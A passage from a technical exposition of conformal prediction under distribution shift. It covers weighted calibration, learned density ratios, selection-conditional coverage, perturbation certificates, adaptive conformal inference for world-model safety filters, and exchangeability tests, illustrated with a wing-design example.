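The proof again assumes we know all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. If case i is the new one, the search produced xᵢ and ordinary sampling produced the other inputs. The probability of this assignment is proportional to w(xᵢ), the ratio of the search's density at xᵢ to that of ordinary sampling. The errors contribute the same factor to every assignment, so they cancel. Case i is therefore the new one with probability w(xᵢ)/W, and the new score is at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the new score with infinity can't lower the margin.

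The guarantee depends on four conditions. First, the shift must be a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the error at a given input stays the same. Second, ordinary sampling must be able to produce every input that the search can produce. If the search produces wing shapes that ordinary sampling cannot, the density ratio is infinite for those shapes and the calibration set contains no information about them. Third, the evaluator must know the ratio up to a constant factor, which cancels from the shares. Fourth, the new input must be independent of the calibration set.

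### The 19 gaps again

Suppose the three wing sections with the largest gaps operate near stall and the other 16 do not. The search makes sections near stall three times as likely relative to the others, and the new section is also near stall. The weights then add up to 16 + 9 + 3 = 28.

| Score | Weight | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 to 0.10 (16 scores) | 16 | 57.1% |
| 0.13 | 3 | 67.9% |
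| 0.17 | 3 | 78.6% |
| 0.24 | 3 | 89.3% |
| New input (infinity) | 3 | 100% |

Weighting raises the 80% margin from 0.10 to 0.24. It raises the 90% margin from 0.17 to infinity, because the calibration scores together have only 89.3% of the total weight. If the new section is not near stall, its weight is 1 and the total is 26, which gives an 80% margin of 0.17 and a 90% margin of 0.24. The margin therefore varies with the input even though the score is the plain gap.

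The margin is finite only if the new input's share of the total weight is at most α. Here α is 10% and the share is 3/28, or 10.7%, so the margin is infinite. This happens even though the effective sample size is larger than the nine inputs an ordinary 90% bound needs. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the calibration weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 25²/43, or about 14.5.

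Stronger shifts reduce the effective sample size more. In the earlier example, a search raised the proportion of inputs near stall from 10% to 70%. The density ratio is then 7 near stall and 1/3 elsewhere, so 200 calibration inputs, 20 of them near stall, have an effective sample size of only 40.

When the search picks the smallest of 100 approximate errors, the ratio is w(x) = 100(1 − F)⁹⁹, where F is the proportion of random designs with a smaller approximate error than x. The engineer can estimate F very precisely because this requires no true errors. But the ratio is about 37 for a design at the first percentile and only 0.6 at the fifth, so nearly all the weight falls on a few designs. A calibration set of 1,000 designs has an effective size of about 20, and the 90% margin is infinite in about 5% of searches. With 200 designs, it is infinite in about 78% of searches. The engineer would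 do much better to run the solver on the 99 winners from the frozen rule.

### Learning the density ratio

When the search rule has no convenient formula, the evaluator can estimate the density ratio with a classifier. She labels the calibration inputs 0 and a sample of search inputs 1, then trains the classifier to estimate the probability h(x) that an input x came from the search. The odds, h(x)/(1 − h(x)), are proportional to the density ratio. Training the classifier doesn't require true errors, so she can generate as many search inputs as she likes.

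Tibshirani and colleagues tested both versions on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data and calibrated its absolute errors on another quarter. They then resampled the test data to favour low frequencies and a thicker layer of slowed air on the wing. Over 5,000 random splits, the average coverage was:

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) |
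|---|---|
| Unweighted, no shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted, shifted inputs | 82.2% |
| True weights, shifted inputs | 90.8% |
| Learned weights, shifted inputs | 91.0% |

With the true weights, coverage varied more across splits than it did without a shift. The researchers reproduced this spread almost exactly by calibrating without weights on a random subset whose size equaled the effective sample size. The formula for effective sample size is therefore a good guide to how far a single margin's coverage may differ from the target.

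The result with learned weights was the same for logistic regression and for random forests, which average many decision trees. But the forests gave a probability of exactly 1, and thus an infinite weight, in about 2% of cases, so the researchers limited all the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the forests' intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression. The data had only five input variables, and the true ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. A wing described by hundreds of coordinates would be a harder test, because a flexible classifier might separate the two samples perfectly even where they overlap.

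A search avoids this difficulty if it selects inputs only by their approximate error. The ratio then depends only on that error, so the evaluator can estimate the ratio without modelling the other coordinates.

### A robot's world model

A robot's controller also determines which inputs a model receives. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) studied a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's camera will see after a given action. Installing a new controller after calibrating the model on data from the old controller changes the mix of situations and actions, but the model and the physics stay the same.

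The experiment used a published model and 192 recorded steps from 15 sessions in which a robot arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. The true error was the distance between the predicted and actual images after a separate vision network had converted each to a list of numbers. The experiment used no approximate error, so the bound was a plain quantile of the true error.

To create an artificial shift, Mittal and Gupta ranked the 192 steps by how far the arm moved and rescaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1. For a step with rescaled rank g, the probability of being drawn was proportional to exp(−λg) in calibration, which favoured small movements, and to exp(λg) in testing, which favoured large ones. Large movements are harder to predict, and the rank correlation between movement and error was 0.82. In each of 50 repetitions, they drew 500 steps for calibration and 10,000 for testing, both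 with replacement.

| Shift λ | Unweighted | True weights | Learned weights | Learned, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The effective sample sizes are for learned weights without clipping. At the strongest shift, the true ratio ranged from 0.05 to 20. Unweighted calibration covered 55.0% of test steps, and learned weights restored coverage to 90.9%. The margin averaged 1.281, slightly wider than the 1.183 without a shift, and was never infinite.

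Clipping, which limits every weight to a maximum, is a common way to stop a few cases from dominating. Clipping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size at the strongest shift from 73 to 125, but lowered coverage to 83.8%. The steps with the largest weights had large movements and large errors, so limiting their weights moved the calibration back towards the easy cases. Anyone comparing the weights by effective sample size alone would have chosen the clipped version.

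The experiment shows that the correction works when the ratio is right, but it gives little evidence about whether an evaluator could learn the ratio in practice. The classifier was a logistic regression on the movement rank, the one variable that Mittal and Gupta used to create the shift. For λ = 1.5, the correct slope was 3, and the fitted slope averaged 3.005. The calibration and test draws also came from the same 192 steps, so the test included no new situations.

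For a real controller, the ratio is the product of two factors: how much more often the robot reaches a given state under the new controller, and how much more often the new controller chooses a given action in that state. The action factor is easy to compute if both controllers' probabilities are known. The state factor equals 1 at the first step if both controllers start from the same distribution of states, but it changes after the first action and then has to be estimated. The guarantee also covers only a single prediction, not a whole sequence of steps.

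### The penalty for wrong weights

Estimated weights are the correct weights for some other distribution. Let Q be the distribution of the search inputs and Q̂ the distribution that the estimated weights imply. Weighted calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α under Q̂. As with any shift, moving from Q̂ to Q can reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between them, so

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂).

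This assumes that the evaluator estimated the weights without using the calibration set. If the true and estimated ratios are both scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution, the penalty is half their average absolute difference.

In the robot experiment at λ = 1.5, the penalty for the learned weights was 0.9 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage was 89.1%. Clipping the weights raised the penalty to 18.7 points and lowered the guaranteed coverage to 71.3%, although the actual coverage was 83.8%.

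Mittal and Gupta could calculate the penalty because they knew the true ratio. An evaluator who has to estimate the ratio doesn't know how wrong the estimate is. For this case, Mittal and Gupta also derive a limit on the penalty from the classifier's regret, the amount by which its average logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier. The limit is loose, and guaranteed only 66.5% coverage at the strongest shift even with a nearly perfect classifier. The regret is also unknown in practice, and bounding it requires further assumptions about the classifier.

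Checking that the reweighted inputs look similar to the search inputs isn't enough either. Mittal and Gupta construct a density that alternates between high and low values on narrow strips. As the strips narrow, the distribution gets very close to uniform by any measure of how far probability has to move, but its total variation distance from uniform stays the same.

### The margin from one weighted sample

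Even with correct weights, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and weighting makes the margin from any single set less reliable. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) bounds the failure rate of a margin computed from one set. The bounds depend mainly on the average density ratio over the fraction α of search inputs where the ratio is largest.

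In his example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of the new one. The ratio is about 21 in the subgroup, but at α = 0.05 the average over the top 5% of new inputs is only 5.2. For his bound, n calibration inputs therefore count as roughly n/5.2, whereas a method based on the maximum ratio would give n/21. This doesn't help with the search that favours sections near stall, because such sections make up 70% of its inputs. The average over the top 10% is therefore the maximum ratio of 7, and 200 calibration inputs count as about 29. This is lower than the effective sample size of 40 because the bound must hold even if all the failures occur near stall.

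Rejection sampling, a simpler method that Pournaderi attributes to Park and co-authors, gives a similar margin. The evaluator keeps each calibration input with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the maximum ratio. In the stall example, she keeps all 20 inputs near stall and about 9 of the other 180. These roughly 29 inputs are an ordinary sample from the search distribution, so she can use any method for exchangeable data, including choosing the rank for high confidence. But she discards most of her measurements, and because the selection is random, another analyst with the same data could get a different margin.

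Clipping is also safe if the evaluator compensates for it. Pournaderi computes how much clipping at a given maximum could reduce coverage, then calibrates at a higher level to make up for the loss. The computation uses only the inputs and their ratios, so the evaluator can choose the maximum before looking at any true errors. Mittal and Gupta clipped their weights without this adjustment.

### When the search has seen the calibration errors

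A fixed density ratio is not enough if the search uses the calibration errors, as when the tester altered the wing section with the largest measured gap. The new input's distribution then depends on the calibration set. Fannjiang and colleagues solve this problem for feedback covariate shift by computing, for each case, how likely the search would have been to choose it if the other n cases had been the data.

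As in full conformal prediction, the procedure tries many possible values for the new case's true error. For each value:

1. Add the new input with this value to the calibration set, which makes n + 1 cases.
2. Leave out one case, refit the model that guides the search on the other n, and compute how likely the search would then be to choose the omitted input.
3. Divide this by the probability of the input under ordinary sampling, which gives the case's weight.
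4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every case, then keep the value if its score does not exceed the weighted (1 − α) quantile.

The resulting set has coverage of at least 1 − α if the search does not depend on the order of the data, can select only inputs that ordinary sampling could produce, and does not change the distribution of the true error at each input.

Most of the computation goes into refitting the model. Fannjiang and colleagues' smallest experiment had 96 measured proteins and 111 possible fitness values, which would require fitting 97 × 111 = 10,767 models for one new protein. Ridge regression (a form of linear regression) and Gaussian processes need only 97 fits because their predictions are linear functions of the supposed fitness value, but this shortcut doesn't work for neural networks.

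Fannjiang and colleagues could compute the weights exactly because they drew the measured proteins uniformly from a complete set of 8,192 variants and chose new ones with probabilities given by a formula. If a search changes an input step by step, there may be no formula for these probabilities, but the evaluator can estimate them by rerunning the search.

It is much easier to keep the calibration errors out of the search. If one part of the measured data guides the search and another is reserved for calibration, the new input is independent of the calibration set, and ordinary weighted conformal prediction applies. An evaluator should usually prefer this unless true errors are so hard to measure that she has too few to split.

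### Several rounds of feedback

In a longer search, each new measurement joins the data and influences the next choice. Prinster and colleagues (2024) derived weights for this case. The weights have to account for the different orders in which the inputs could have appeared, and the number of terms after t rounds grows like (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t). With 32 initial cases and five rounds, there are about 52 million terms. Keeping only the terms for the two most recent rounds reduces the number to 36 × 37 = 1,332, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

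The approximation worked well in simulations based on the same protein data. With ridge regression and two recent rounds, average coverage stayed at or above the target in all five rounds for both types of fluorescence, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction both fell below the target at some point. With a neural network, a separate calibration set and three or four recent rounds, coverage held for all ten rounds tested. In active learning, which selects the measurements whose predictions are most uncertain, coverage held for 70 rounds.

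With the neural network, some intervals were infinite, which Prinster and colleagues take as a sign that the search was moving too aggressively. When they limited how strongly the search could favour particular inputs, the intervals were reliably finite without losing coverage.

### Keeping a search where the bound is useful

Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, proposed directing Bayesian optimization towards inputs for which conformal prediction still gives useful intervals. In their introductory example, the intervals stop being useful once the new input's share of the total weight exceeds α. The bound is then infinite, as it was for the new wing section, whose share was 10.7%. Setting α to 1 removes the restriction, and a smaller α keeps the search closer to the existing data.

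They report that coverage at the chosen inputs often improved considerably without making the search less efficient. But they acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply once the search has collected its own data, since those data are no longer independent draws. The weights for several rounds correct for this dependence, but only if the search's choices are fixed without reference to the resulting intervals. If the evaluator uses the intervals to decide where to search, she introduces another dependence on the calibration data.

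### Limiting the policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, include this decision in the calibration. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, such as choosing an input to test. The method starts from a safe policy whose average loss is known to be acceptable, and from a new policy that performs better but may be unsafe. It then limits how far the new policy may depart from the safe one. For a cap β, each action's probability is proportional to the smaller of

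- its probability under the new policy, and
- β times its probability under the safe policy.

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. To choose β, the method starts with the smallest value and raises it gradually. At each step, it estimates the average loss under the capped policy by reweighting the losses observed under the safe policy and adding the largest possible loss for the unseen action, multiplied by that action's weight. It stops before this estimate exceeds α.

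An evaluator could apply this to an error bound by counting a loss of 1 whenever the bound fails. In the stall example, the fixed margin fails for 5% of moderate sections and 55% of those near stall, so the search raised the failure rate from 10% to 40%. Suppose the engineer can accept 20%. Ignoring the allowance for the unseen action, a cap of about 1.29 achieves this by reducing the proportion near stall to 30%. To apply the cap, she can run the search as before, keep every moderate section and keep about 18% of those near stall at random, without recomputing the search's probabilities.

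The margin stays the same, but she gives up some of the inputs the search would have chosen. This is reasonable for a designer who wants good wings with trustworthy estimates. A tester looking for failures would lose the region that interests her most, so she would do better to measure true errors there.

Estimating the loss for every cap and picking the largest one that looks safe would favour caps whose loss happened to be underestimated, much like choosing the tightest of several margins. Stopping at the first unacceptable cap makes the selection more cautious but does not remove the problem completely. The theorem limits the average loss to

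α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 24%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

In active learning on three datasets, the method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while the model's error fell. The error was sometimes lower than without the cap, perhaps because the search wasted less effort on forbidden inputs. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. Caps with a tolerance above 60% slightly improved the best results, but they allow most proposals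 to be invalid, so this is better evidence of search efficiency than of safety.

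## Corrections for selected, perturbed and sequential inputs

Reweighting requires a density ratio, which an evaluator often can't write down or estimate. She doesn't need one if she selects inputs from an ordinary pool by a known rule, if someone alters an ordinary input by a limited amount, or if inputs arrive one at a time and she measures the true error after each.

### Selecting from an ordinary pool

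Suppose the engineer has 200 random wing sections with known true errors and a pool of 100 further random sections. She computes the approximate error ê of every section in the pool, keeps the ten with the smallest values and wants an upper limit on their true errors. The ordinary margin is too small for them, just as it was for the smallest of 100. Jin and Ren correct this by calibrating only on inputs that the rule would also have picked:

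1. Take one of the ten selected sections and put a calibration section in its place in the pool.
2. Apply the selection rule to the altered pool. If it picks the calibration section, keep that section as a reference case.
3. Repeat this for every calibration section, then compute the conformal quantile of the reference gaps.

For the ten smallest values, the engineer doesn't need to rerun anything. Removing one of the ten opens a place, which a calibration section takes if its ê is below the eleventh smallest value in the original pool. This cut-off is the same for all ten sections, so they share one margin.

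On average, about 22 of the 200 calibration sections fall below the cut-off. In the earlier example, where the true error and the signal's noise were independent and equally variable, the ordinary margin of 1.28 covers little more than half of the ten selected sections. The margin from the reference cases is typically about 2.2, which restores 90% coverage. In roughly 2% of draws, fewer than nine calibration sections fall below the cut-off and the margin is infinite.

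To see why this works, suppose we know the reference cases and one selected section as a group, but not which one came from the pool. Exchangeability makes each member equally likely to be the one from the pool. The selection doesn't change these probabilities, because the rule would have selected any member of the group in that place. The usual rank argument therefore applies within the group. This requires that the rule ignore the order of the calibration inputs, and that the calibration inputs and the new input be exchangeable given the rest of the pool.

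The resulting guarantee is called selection-conditional coverage. When the rule selects a given input, the limit holds at least 90% of the time. Because the engineer always selects ten sections, at most one of the ten limits fails on average. This doesn't follow if the number of selected inputs varies, as Jin and Ren show with a counterexample. An evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping only the calibration inputs that can be swapped with the selected input without changing how many inputs are selected.

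A more selective rule requires more calibration data. If the rule selects the ten smallest values from a pool of 10,000, the engineer would need more than 8,000 calibration sections to expect nine reference cases.

The selection rule may also use the calibration errors. For example, the engineer might keep only sections whose ordinary upper limit, ê + q, is below her tolerance. A swap would then move the new section's unknown true error into the calibration set and could change q, so she has to consider different possible values of that error, as in full conformal prediction. Jin and Ren show that a swap can move q only to a neighbouring score in the sorted list, which keeps the computation short. They tested this on predictions of the length of intensive care stays, using 3,000 calibration patients and selecting patients whose ordinary interval was at most five days wide. For the selected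 patients, the ordinary intervals contained the true length of stay less often than the target rate, while the corrected intervals reached it.

Selection can raise or lower the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction sets, and the direction can depend on the nonconformity score. In a test on about 41,000 chemical compounds, one score gave too little coverage for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too much for those with the highest, while another score did the opposite.

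### When the search created the pool

The swap argument assumes that a calibration section could just as well have been in the pool, which is false if the pool is the latest generation of shapes from a search. Suppose the search has filled the pool with sections near stall. The reference cases then have approximate errors ê as small as those of the selected sections, but most of them operate at moderate angles. The margin computed from them can therefore be too small for the selected sections, just as the ordinary margin was when the search moved towards stall.

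The engineer can fix this by stopping the search, running the solver on a random part of the pool, and using that part as the calibration set for the rest. The random split makes the two parts exchangeable, and she can then apply the selection rule to the rest. Each generation she wants to use requires new solver runs.

### Altering an ordinary input within a limit

A tester may start from a random wing section and alter it, within a fixed limit, to make the gap as large as possible. The altered section is not exchangeable with the calibration sections, but the original is. The engineer can therefore calibrate on the worst-case score s*(x), the largest score of any input within the limit around x. If the tester alters x to x′, then

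s(x′) ≤ s*(x) ≤ q,

where the first inequality always holds and the second holds with probability at least 1 − α. The engineer never needs to see the original section, and the tester may know the model, the error signal and even the margin.

Computing s* exactly would require the true error of every permitted alteration, but an upper limit on s* is enough. If no permitted alteration can raise the gap by more than 0.05, each worst-case gap is at most the measured gap plus 0.05. The 90% margin from the 19 gaps then rises from 0.17 to 0.22. The limit on the size of alterations applies to the total distance from the random section, so a search that takes fifty steps of the permitted size will probably leave the region the margin covers.

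### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses random noise to limit how much an alteration can change a score. It starts from the same kind of certificate as *RRISE*, which runs a classifier on about 2,000 noisy copies of an image. If the certificate approves an image, no alteration within the limit changes the predicted class. To reduce computation, the paper replaces the certificate with a proxy, which runs the classifier on one noisy copy and approves the image if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an image whose predicted class an attacker has changed.

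They choose the threshold as follows:

1. Run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only the images it rejects can lead to false approvals.
2. Add one draw of noise to each image and record the classifier's confidence.
3. For each possible threshold, count the rejected images that the proxy would approve, add 1 and divide by n + 1.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is at most a reduced level α′.

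The reduced level makes room for the alteration. The noise prevents the probability of approval from changing abruptly between similar images. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and an alteration of length r, a probability p can rise at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The calibration therefore uses

α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this level is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. Because of the added 1, the result in step 3 is never below 1/(n + 1), so a level of 0.08% requires about 1,200 calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, which is probably why they give no result for the basic method for r = 0.75.

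The table shows their results for a standard image classifier on the ImageNet dataset.

| Length of alteration | Approved by full certificate | Approved by proxy | Counted as false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

The false approvals appear to include every image that the proxy approves and the full certificate rejects. This count overstates the true rate of false approvals, because the certificate also rejects some images whose predicted class no permitted alteration could change. The proxy runs the classifier 51 times per image, including 50 runs to determine the predicted class, while the full certificate runs it 2,000 times. A user can run the full certificate on only the images that the proxy rejects. At r = 0.14, this takes an average of 829 runs per image and approves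 72.4% of images.

As with *RRISE*, the permitted failure rate applies to all inputs, not only to the approved ones. In a test on news articles, where the attacker could insert up to five words or word fragments, the proxy approved 4.5% of the texts, and the full certificate rejected about three quarters of those. The error rate was still below the permitted 5%, because these false approvals made up only 3.3% of all texts. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate such errors, like monitoring or deciding when to run the full certificate. They also assume that the attacker cannot influence which images arrive, whereas a search for failures selects the starting points as well as the perturbations.

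### An unknown shift of limited size

An evaluator may know only that the new distribution is close to the old one. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh study this case in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, for machines that engineers test in a simulator before using them in the real world. They fit a fast model to simulated runs and calibrate its errors on further simulated runs. They then assume that the real distribution of these errors is within a distance τ of the simulated one, and make the margin wide enough to hold for every distribution within that distance.

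If τ limits the total variation distance, coverage falls by at most τ, as before, so calibrating at the level α − τ guarantees 1 − α after the shift. With the 19 gaps, α = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the engineer uses the margin for 95%, which is 0.24 instead of 0.17. Hashemi and colleagues use a general formula that also works for other distances. For total variation it gives the level

1 − (1 + 1/n)(1 − α + τ),

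which is slightly stricter. With 1,000 calibration inputs the level is 4.9% instead of 5%, but with 19 it is zero and the margin is infinite. In either version, no finite margin is possible if τ is as large as α.

This rules out the search that favoured sections near stall, for which the total variation distance was 0.6. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new distribution, is less restrictive. It is about 1.03 for this search, and the general formula gives a finite margin in principle. But the engineer would need roughly the 99.9999% quantile of the gaps, which requires about 800,000 calibration inputs.

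Stricter quantiles are therefore better suited to mild shifts, such as the one from a good simulator to the real machine. The evaluator also has to choose τ, and she can't check her choice without true errors from the new distribution.

### Learning from each result

In a sequential test, the engineer gives a limit for one wing section, runs the solver on it and then moves to the next. This is useful if she has to act on the limit before the solver finishes. Let err(t) be 1 if the limit fails in round t and 0 if it holds. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses a working level α(t) and updates it after each round:

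α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t)).

The margin in round t is the 1 − α(t) quantile of the earlier gaps, and the step size λ determines how quickly it adjusts. If the limit fails, the working level α(t) drops by λ(1 − α), which widens the next margin. If the limit holds, α(t) rises by λα, which allows a narrower margin. When α(t) is 0 or less, the margin is infinite and the limit can't fail. When α(t) is 1 or more, the margin is minus infinity and the limit always fails.

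The long-run failure rate approaches α for any sequence of inputs:

1. *The working level cannot drift far.* Below 0 the limit always holds, so the level rises again. Above 1 the limit always fails, so the level falls. No step is larger than λ, so the level stays between −λ and 1 + λ.
2. *The updates add up.* After T rounds, α(T+1) − α(1) equals λ times the difference between αT and the number of failures.
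3. *Dividing by λT gives the failure rate.* It differs from α by |α(T+1) − α(1)|/(λT). The numerator is bounded, so the difference shrinks towards zero as T grows.

If α(1) = α, the difference is at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT). For α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, that is 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. The proof uses no probabilities, so the bound still holds when the search reacts to every earlier result or the model is retrained between rounds.

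### What the long-run rate leaves open

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 earlier gaps when her search enters a region where every new gap is larger than all the previous ones. She uses α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

| Round | α(t) | Margin | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% quantile | fails |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% quantile | fails |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% quantile | fails |
| 4 to 11 | −0.035 to 0 | infinite | holds |
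| 12 | 0.005 | 99.5% quantile | fails |

The guarantee doesn't apply to individual rounds, so two failures in a row don't make the third limit safe. From round 12 onwards, each failure leads to nine infinite margins and then another finite margin that fails. The failure rate settles at exactly 10%, the guaranteed rate, although no finite limit ever holds. An evaluator judging a sequence of adaptive limits should therefore check how many were finite and how often those held.

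Angelopoulos and colleagues analyze a version that adjusts the margin directly, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. With a constant step size, the margin's actual coverage swings close to both 0% and 100% infinitely often, even if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the distribution of the scores stabilizes, coverage converges to the target. But with smaller steps, the margin adapts more slowly when a search moves to a new region.

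### World models that observe their own errors

A robot learns its world model's error soon after each prediction, when the next camera image arrives. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use this error in a safety filter, which overrides the robot's planned action if the predicted outcome looks unsafe. The world model predicts the robot's next state as a list of numbers. When the next image arrives, a second network infers the actual state from it, and the error is the distance between the predicted and inferred states. Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a radius around the next prediction. The filter then searches within this radius for the least safe state and uses it to decide whether to override the action.

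Cao and Bansal demonstrated the filter with a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. A slippery zone, absent from the training data, made the car move 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. Filters from earlier work intervened too late, and the car crashed. One relied on disagreement within an ensemble, which stayed low even though the predictions were wrong. The new filter detected larger errors as soon as the car entered the zone and steered the car away in time. They also report fewer failures in further simulations and on a real robot.

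Their formal guarantee is weaker than the one for adaptive conformal inference alone. An infinite radius would include states that make no physical sense, so they cap it, and the limit can then fail however low the working level is. They set the cap from separate calibration runs. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is then at most

α + α_traj + r,

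where α_traj is the share of steps that the cap may miss in an ordinary run, and r shrinks with the length of the run. This requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. If those did not include a slippery zone, the theorem does not apply to the demonstration. The reference is also imperfect, because the second network uses the world model's prediction as well as the image, so a wrong prediction could influence the state it infers.

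One of the filters that failed in the slippery zone also uses adaptive conformal inference. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the predicted safety of an action with a second estimate that they compute after the next observation. If the first estimate is repeatedly too optimistic, the margin becomes infinite and a backup controller takes over. They report fewer safety violations than with a fixed threshold, and describe their guarantee as soft. It limits only how often, in the long run, the two estimates disagree by more than the margin. Both estimates come from the same learned function, and Cao and Bansal point out that they can agree while both are wrong about the real world.

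### Measuring only some of the true errors

Adaptive conformal inference needs the true error after every round, which is hard to obtain if each one takes a solver run or a human rating. If the engineer measures only some inputs and updates the level only on those, the proof limits the failure rate only among the measured inputs. If she chooses them at random, this rate is a fair estimate of the rate among the others. If she measures only inputs with a high approximate error, she will never count failures where the approximate error is low but the true error is high.

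*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter case in which the evaluator either issues a prediction set or asks for the correct answer, but never both. This can happen when an automatic monitor passes some cases to a human and decides the rest alone. In each round, the method asks for the answer with a small fixed probability. When it does, it calculates how each candidate threshold would have performed, and gives this result extra weight to make up for the rounds without an answer. In the other rounds, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those that have performed well.

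Over T rounds, the method asks for an answer in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them on average, which is 10% for 1,000 rounds and 1% for a million. With M candidate thresholds, their performance bound implies an expected coverage of at least

β − (1 + 2√(ln M)) · T^(−1/3),

where β is a number of the user's choice and every request for an answer counts as a failure. With eleven thresholds, the loss is at most 41 percentage points for 1,000 rounds and about 4 points for a million. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only over very long sequences. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing more cleverly when to ask cannot improve the worst case.

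They assume that the sequence of inputs is fixed in advance, possibly by an opponent. A search that reacts to the answers violates this assumption, because the answers depend on when the method happens to request them. If the true error were available after every round, the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference would still hold for such a search.

### Detecting that exchangeability has failed

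An evaluator who isn't sure whether she needs any of these corrections can monitor her data with a conformal martingale, which works like a series of bets against exchangeability. She starts with a capital of 1 and computes a conformal p-value for each new gap by comparing it with all the earlier ones. She then multiplies her capital by 2(1 − p), which is above 1 if the gap is unusually large and below 1 if it is small. Under exchangeability, and without ties, the p-values are independent and this factor averages at most 1, so she can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so if it does, she can reject exchangeability at the 5% level, however long she has been watching. Five p-values of 0.05 in a row at the start would be enough, because 1.9⁵ is about 25. But this simple bet loses capital quickly on ordinary data, and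 after 100 ordinary inputs she would typically need about 50 such p-values in a row. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore use a bet of this kind only as an illustration and refer to more efficient ones. Using ê in place of the gap requires no true errors, but the test can then miss a change in the error signal's accuracy.
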